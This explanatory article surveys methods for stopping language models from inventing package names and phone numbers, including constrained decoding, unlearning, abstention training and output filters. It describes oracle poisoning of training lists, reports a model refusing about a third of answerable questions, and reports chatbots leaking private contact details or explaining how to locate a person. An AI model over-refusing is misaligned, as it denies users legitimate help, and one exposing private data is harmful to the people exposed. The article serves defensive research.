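If the registry blocks the name instead, the installation still fails visibly and nobody has to maintain a package. But a registry can block only the names its operators know about, and researchers may have trouble reporting them. When Churilov tried to send his list to npm, its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site redirected him to a bug bounty program he considered unsuitable.

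## Can models be made to stop inventing identifiers?

Developers can also try to prevent invented identifiers instead of catching them afterward. For Python packages, one method reduces the share of nonexistent names to zero, because PyPI publishes a complete list of valid names. No comparable public list shows which phone number belongs to which company, so developers have to train the model to answer "I don't know" or limit which numbers it can show.

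### Writing only names on a list

PackMonitor, a program from Xiting Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, prevents a model from writing the name of a package that isn't on PyPI. It starts working only once the model begins an install command. At each step, it works out which tokens could still lead to a listed name and sets the probability of every other token to zero. Researchers call this constrained decoding.

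Suppose the list contains only numpy, pandas and pillow, and the model has written "pip install p". It gives the token "andas" a 30 per cent probability, "illow" 20 per cent, and tokens that would start an unlisted name the other 50 per cent. PackMonitor rules out those other tokens, which raises the probabilities of "andas" and "illow" to 60 and 40 per cent. Once the model has written "pandas", it has to end the name there, because no other name on the list starts with "pandas".

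The real list had 706,618 names. Converting a list of that size into a form the program can search takes about 4.4 seconds, so PackMonitor does this once and reloads the result in under a tenth of a second.

The team tested PackMonitor on five open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. It reduced the share of packages named by the models that did not exist from between 3.3 and 8.4 per cent to zero. Answers took 7 to 28 per cent longer, which added at most about 0.6 seconds.

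But a package can exist and still be the wrong one. In the example, half of the probability was on unlisted names, perhaps because the model hadn't learned the name of a suitable package and was about to make one up. PackMonitor makes it choose pandas or pillow anyway. If the programmer needs neither, an install command that would have failed now installs the wrong package.

Liu and colleagues did not check whether the packages were suitable. They found that the models' scores on a standard coding test stayed exactly the same, but that test asks for short functions that seldom need an install command, so PackMonitor would rarely have intervened.

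The guarantee depends on which list of packages PackMonitor uses. PyPI's list includes any invented name that an attacker has already registered, so PackMonitor allows it. A company could use its own list of approved packages instead. The tested version also covers only "pip install" commands in chat answers, not the files in which many projects list their packages.

A list of phone numbers in service would backfire in the same way as guessing again until a number works. A useful list would have to give each number's owner, and the software could then look up the right number without the model writing it.

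### Training invented names away

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen and colleagues instead change the model's weights, using a method they call adaptive unlearning. They had a model answer 20 programming questions that they had chosen because they produced many invented names. A program then looked up each package in a saved copy of PyPI's list. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the following total:

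loss = L(real) + 1.25 × L(invented) + L(other)

The first term falls as the model gives more probability to names the program found on the list, and the second falls as it gives less to names the program did not find. The third keeps the rest of the text, including the code, close to what the model wrote before.

Once a question stopped producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model reworded it and training continued on the new version. The rewording was meant to change the model's general habit rather than its answer to one wording. Without it, more than 10 per cent of the names were still invented.

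The share of invented names fell from 21.2 to 2.6 per cent for a DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.8 to 6.1 per cent for one with 16 billion. Spracklen and colleagues tested the models on 40 questions not used in training, but each reworded one of the original 20, so the results don't show how well the method works on new programming tasks.

The smaller model's average score on four coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0 to 68.6 per cent, but the larger model's fell from 77.4 to 73.2. With a simpler method, which only trains the model against the invented names, 13.8 per cent of the larger model's names were still invented, but its coding hardly changed. A developer therefore has to decide whether fewer invented names are worth some loss of coding ability. An earlier attempt at retraining reduced coding ability much more. Liu and colleagues report that it lowered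 one model's rate of invention from 16.1 to 2.7 per cent, but also its score on a coding test from 72.6 to 45.7 per cent.

An attacker can exploit adaptive unlearning. Suppose a model often invents a certain package name, and an attacker registers it a week before the developer saves a copy of PyPI's list. The program finds the name on the list and counts it as real, so training makes the model recommend the attacker's package more often, and nothing in the process alerts the developer.

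Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and say that developers should check the list for such packages before training. Only about 1 per cent of the names in Churilov's study became packages within six months, but an attacker would presumably choose the names that models invent most often. Training on an older copy of the list would leave out recent attacks, but it would also teach the model to avoid genuine new packages. PackMonitor has the same weakness, but its operator can fix a mistake by deleting one name from the list, whereas a developer who had used adaptive unlearning would have to retrain the model.

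### Cheaper changes to the prompt or the choice of tokens

Djire and colleagues compared seven defenses that leave the models' weights unchanged, on the same eight small models and four programming languages they used to count invented names. The table gives the average share of invented names across all 32 combinations of model and language.

| Method | How it works | Invented names (%) |
|---|---|---|
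| Ordinary sampling | Picks among the likely tokens at random | 29.7 |
| Retrieval | Adds information about real packages to the prompt | 18.1 |
| Greedy decoding | Always picks the most likely token | 25.6 |
| Self-refinement | Has the model review and revise its answer up to five times | 25.6 |
| Nudging | Takes the next token from a second model when the first is unsure | 26.5 |
| Contrastive decoding | Favors tokens that a stronger model rates higher than a weaker one does | 29.8 |
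| ALCD | Works like DoLa, but only where the model is unsure | 33.8 |
| DoLa | Favors tokens that gain probability in the later stages of the model's calculation | 38.0 |

Retrieval, which puts real package names in the prompt, had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations. It roughly halved the average for Python, from 22.2 to 11.5 per cent, but raised the average for JavaScript from 23.4 to 36.1 per cent. Djire and colleagues suspect the increase came from a problem with how they searched npm's packages. Retrieval also did little for four of the five models in Liu and colleagues' tests.

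Two DeepSeek-Coder models strongly affect these averages. With DoLa, they invented between 54 and 91 per cent of their package names. Without those two models, DoLa's average would be 23.1 per cent, which is better than ordinary sampling, and nudging would be about level with retrieval at 17 per cent. A developer would therefore have to test each method on the model they plan to use.

None of the methods worked well when the researchers asked for packages that don't exist. Retrieval or self-refinement had the lowest rate of invented names in 29 of the 32 combinations, but even with retrieval, 41.5 per cent of Mistral 7B's Python package names were invented, compared with 65.6 per cent under ordinary sampling. Methods that only change how tokens are chosen add no information about which packages exist, so a fake name in the question can easily end up in the answer.

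### When a low rate comes from refusing

A defense can also appear to work because the model produces fewer identifiers. When Liu and colleagues combined retrieval with self-refinement, the share of invented package names from Meta's CodeLlama fell from 6.3 to 1.3 per cent, but the number of packages it named also fell, from 1,004 to 231.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* has a clearer example. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented names per package mention (5.02 per cent) but the lowest per answer, because it refused so many questions. Churilov counts a refusal as an answer without an invented name, so the last column of the table excludes refusals.

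| Model | Questions refused (%) | Invented name, all questions (%) | Invented name, answered questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27 | 2.34 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97 | 2.66 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51 | 2.15 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77 | 2.75 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11 | 3.39 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini drops from first place to third. It refused about 12,600 of 39,969 questions. If it had answered them with the same error rate as the rest, about 12,200 answers would have contained no invented package name and about 400 would have contained one, a ratio of about 30 to 1. Most of the questions it refused were probably answerable, because Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 1.27 per cent of the same set.

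These refusals may not show caution. Churilov counts any response without usable code as a refusal, including an empty one, and he ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. The refused questions could also have been harder than average, in which case answering them would have produced more than 400 inventions.

A model that refused every question would never invent an identifier, so the rate of invention means little unless the researcher also reports how often the model refuses questions it could have answered. A test could measure both by asking for the phone numbers of some companies that exist and some that don't. A good model would give the correct numbers for the real companies and decline to give any for the others.

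### Training a model to say it doesn't know

The usual scoring system rewards guessing, as an earlier section explains, but developers can change the reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer during training. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

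Guessing has a positive expected score only if p, the probability of being right, is more than 50 per cent. A model that guessed the last four digits of a phone number would therefore lose almost a full point on average. A developer who considers wrong phone numbers especially harmful could raise the penalty to 9 points, so that guessing would have a positive expected score only if p were above 90 per cent.

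Wei and colleagues trained two small open models and tested them on four sets of factual questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, without a search tool, the average share of wrong answers fell from 53.1 to 20.5 per cent, while correct answers fell only from 32.1 to 31.0 per cent. For Qwen 2.5 7B, wrong answers fell further, from 61.4 to 12.9 per cent, but so did correct ones, from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent. When the researchers gave "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, −1, the models almost stopped using it.

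Training a model to abstain can easily make it abstain too often. An older method, R-Tuning, finds the questions a model always gets wrong and trains it to answer those with "I don't know". In Wei and colleagues' comparison, this reduced Qwen's correct answers from 22.7 to 9.8 per cent. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which refusing can become a model's usual response early in training. Its training method reduced wrong answers on a set of general-knowledge questions by 38.6 per cent for one model and 20.3 per cent for another, and both models also gave more correct answers.

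The best current models vary widely in how readily they abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, with no penalty for refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68 per cent, and scored 46, so it answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. When it didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one roughly two-thirds of the time instead of abstaining.

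Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54, because it gave a wrong answer to only 11 per cent of the questions it didn't get right. These figures imply that it answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly. Per 100 questions, it gave about 9 fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong ones, which would usually be a good trade for phone numbers.

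This is also a large improvement in one year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. The questions have changed since, but the company removed those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

None of these tests covers phone numbers or email addresses. A model that answers "I don't know" to a question about law or medicine may still fill in a plausible phone number, particularly in a letter or form that needs one.

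### Filters for phone numbers

A company can also filter the model's output, deleting any string of digits formatted like a phone number or masking some of its digits. Because the filter checks only the format, it works equally well whether the model made the number up, remembered it or copied it from a faulty listing. It would have stopped Gemini from giving out Fernando's number.

Hiding every phone number would also have hidden the pharmacy's real one. The man in the OECD's train company case wanted a helpline number, and a chatbot that hid every number could not have given him one. Masking the last few digits doesn't help either, since nobody can call an incomplete number. A simple filter would also remove harmless strings that look like phone numbers, such as order numbers or the ten-digit ISBNs on old paperbacks.

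Hiding the number of a poison center or a suicide helpline could lead to a death. Many of these lines have ordinary long numbers that a filter can't distinguish from private ones by format alone. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI promises both to protect people's privacy and to give them easy access to reliable safety information. A filter that blocks all phone numbers protects privacy but reduces that access.

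Companies could avoid this problem by having people check a list of emergency lines for each country and having the software insert those numbers, so the model never has to write them. For other organizations, the filter could let a number through only if the same digits appear on a web page the chatbot found, and show the user a link to the page. This check is easy to automate. It would block every number the model made up, unless the number happened to be on the page, but it wouldn't block a wrong number copied from a faulty listing.

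Chatbots' safeguards for private individuals don't always work. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) says that Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave out home addresses, phone numbers and emails of people who weren't public figures, often in response to a simple question. When Novak tested Grok for Gizmodo in May 2026, it refused to give out his number. xAI may have tightened its rules by then, but one test can't establish that.

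The wording of a request can also affect what a chatbot reveals. When a researcher at the American privacy group EPIC asked Gemini for someone's home address, it replied that it couldn't provide home addresses or private contact details. When the researcher asked a second question, Gemini gave instructions for physically locating a person. Blocking the address is of limited use if the chatbot will explain how to find it.

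### Placeholders that reach nobody

Sometimes the user wants a made-up identifier, for example in a sample letter, a short story or test data for a program. The model can then use one that the issuer has reserved for such uses.

In North America, the numbers reserved for fictional use are 555-0100 to 555-0199 in each ordinary area code. Among numbers starting with 800, only 800-555-0199 is reserved. Other 555 numbers may be in use. For example, 555-1212 reaches directory enquiries. A model that has learned only to use 555 could therefore still write a working number.

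Ofcom, the British regulator, sets aside ranges of 1,000 numbers for television and radio drama. They include 020 7946 0000 to 0999 for London and 07700 900000 to 900999 for mobile phones. For web and email addresses, internet standards reserve the domains example.com, example.net and example.org, and every name ending in .invalid, which never connects to a real site or mailbox.

Film and television producers have learned why such ranges are useful. In 2021, the South Korean series *Squid Game* repeated the mistake made in *Bruce Almighty* by showing a working phone number. The number, printed on a business card, belonged to a member of the public, who received thousands of calls and messages. Netflix edited it out. A 2008 episode of the BBC's *Doctor Who* prominently showed the Doctor's mobile number, but it came from Ofcom's drama range, so viewers who tried it couldn't disturb anyone.

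Something similar happened with donotreply.com, an email domain that many companies assumed nobody used. In 2008 Brian Krebs reported in the Washington Post that companies, including banks, had been sending automated messages from addresses at that domain. Its owner, a man in Seattle, received customers' replies and the companies' undelivered messages, some containing confidential information. The companies could have avoided this by using addresses ending in .invalid.

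None of the studies described here measures how often chatbots use reserved numbers and domains in examples. A researcher could ask several chatbots for sample letters, character profiles and test data, then count how many of the phone numbers fall in reserved ranges. The results might differ by country, since 555 numbers appear in many American films and scripts, while Ofcom's ranges are much less familiar.

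A reserved number is suitable only when the user knows it's fictional. If someone asks for a plumber's number and the chatbot gives one starting with 555-01, no stranger gets a call, but the user may still waste time on a wrong number. In a letter or a form, a label such as "[plumber's phone number]" is better because it shows what is missing and can't be dialed by mistake.
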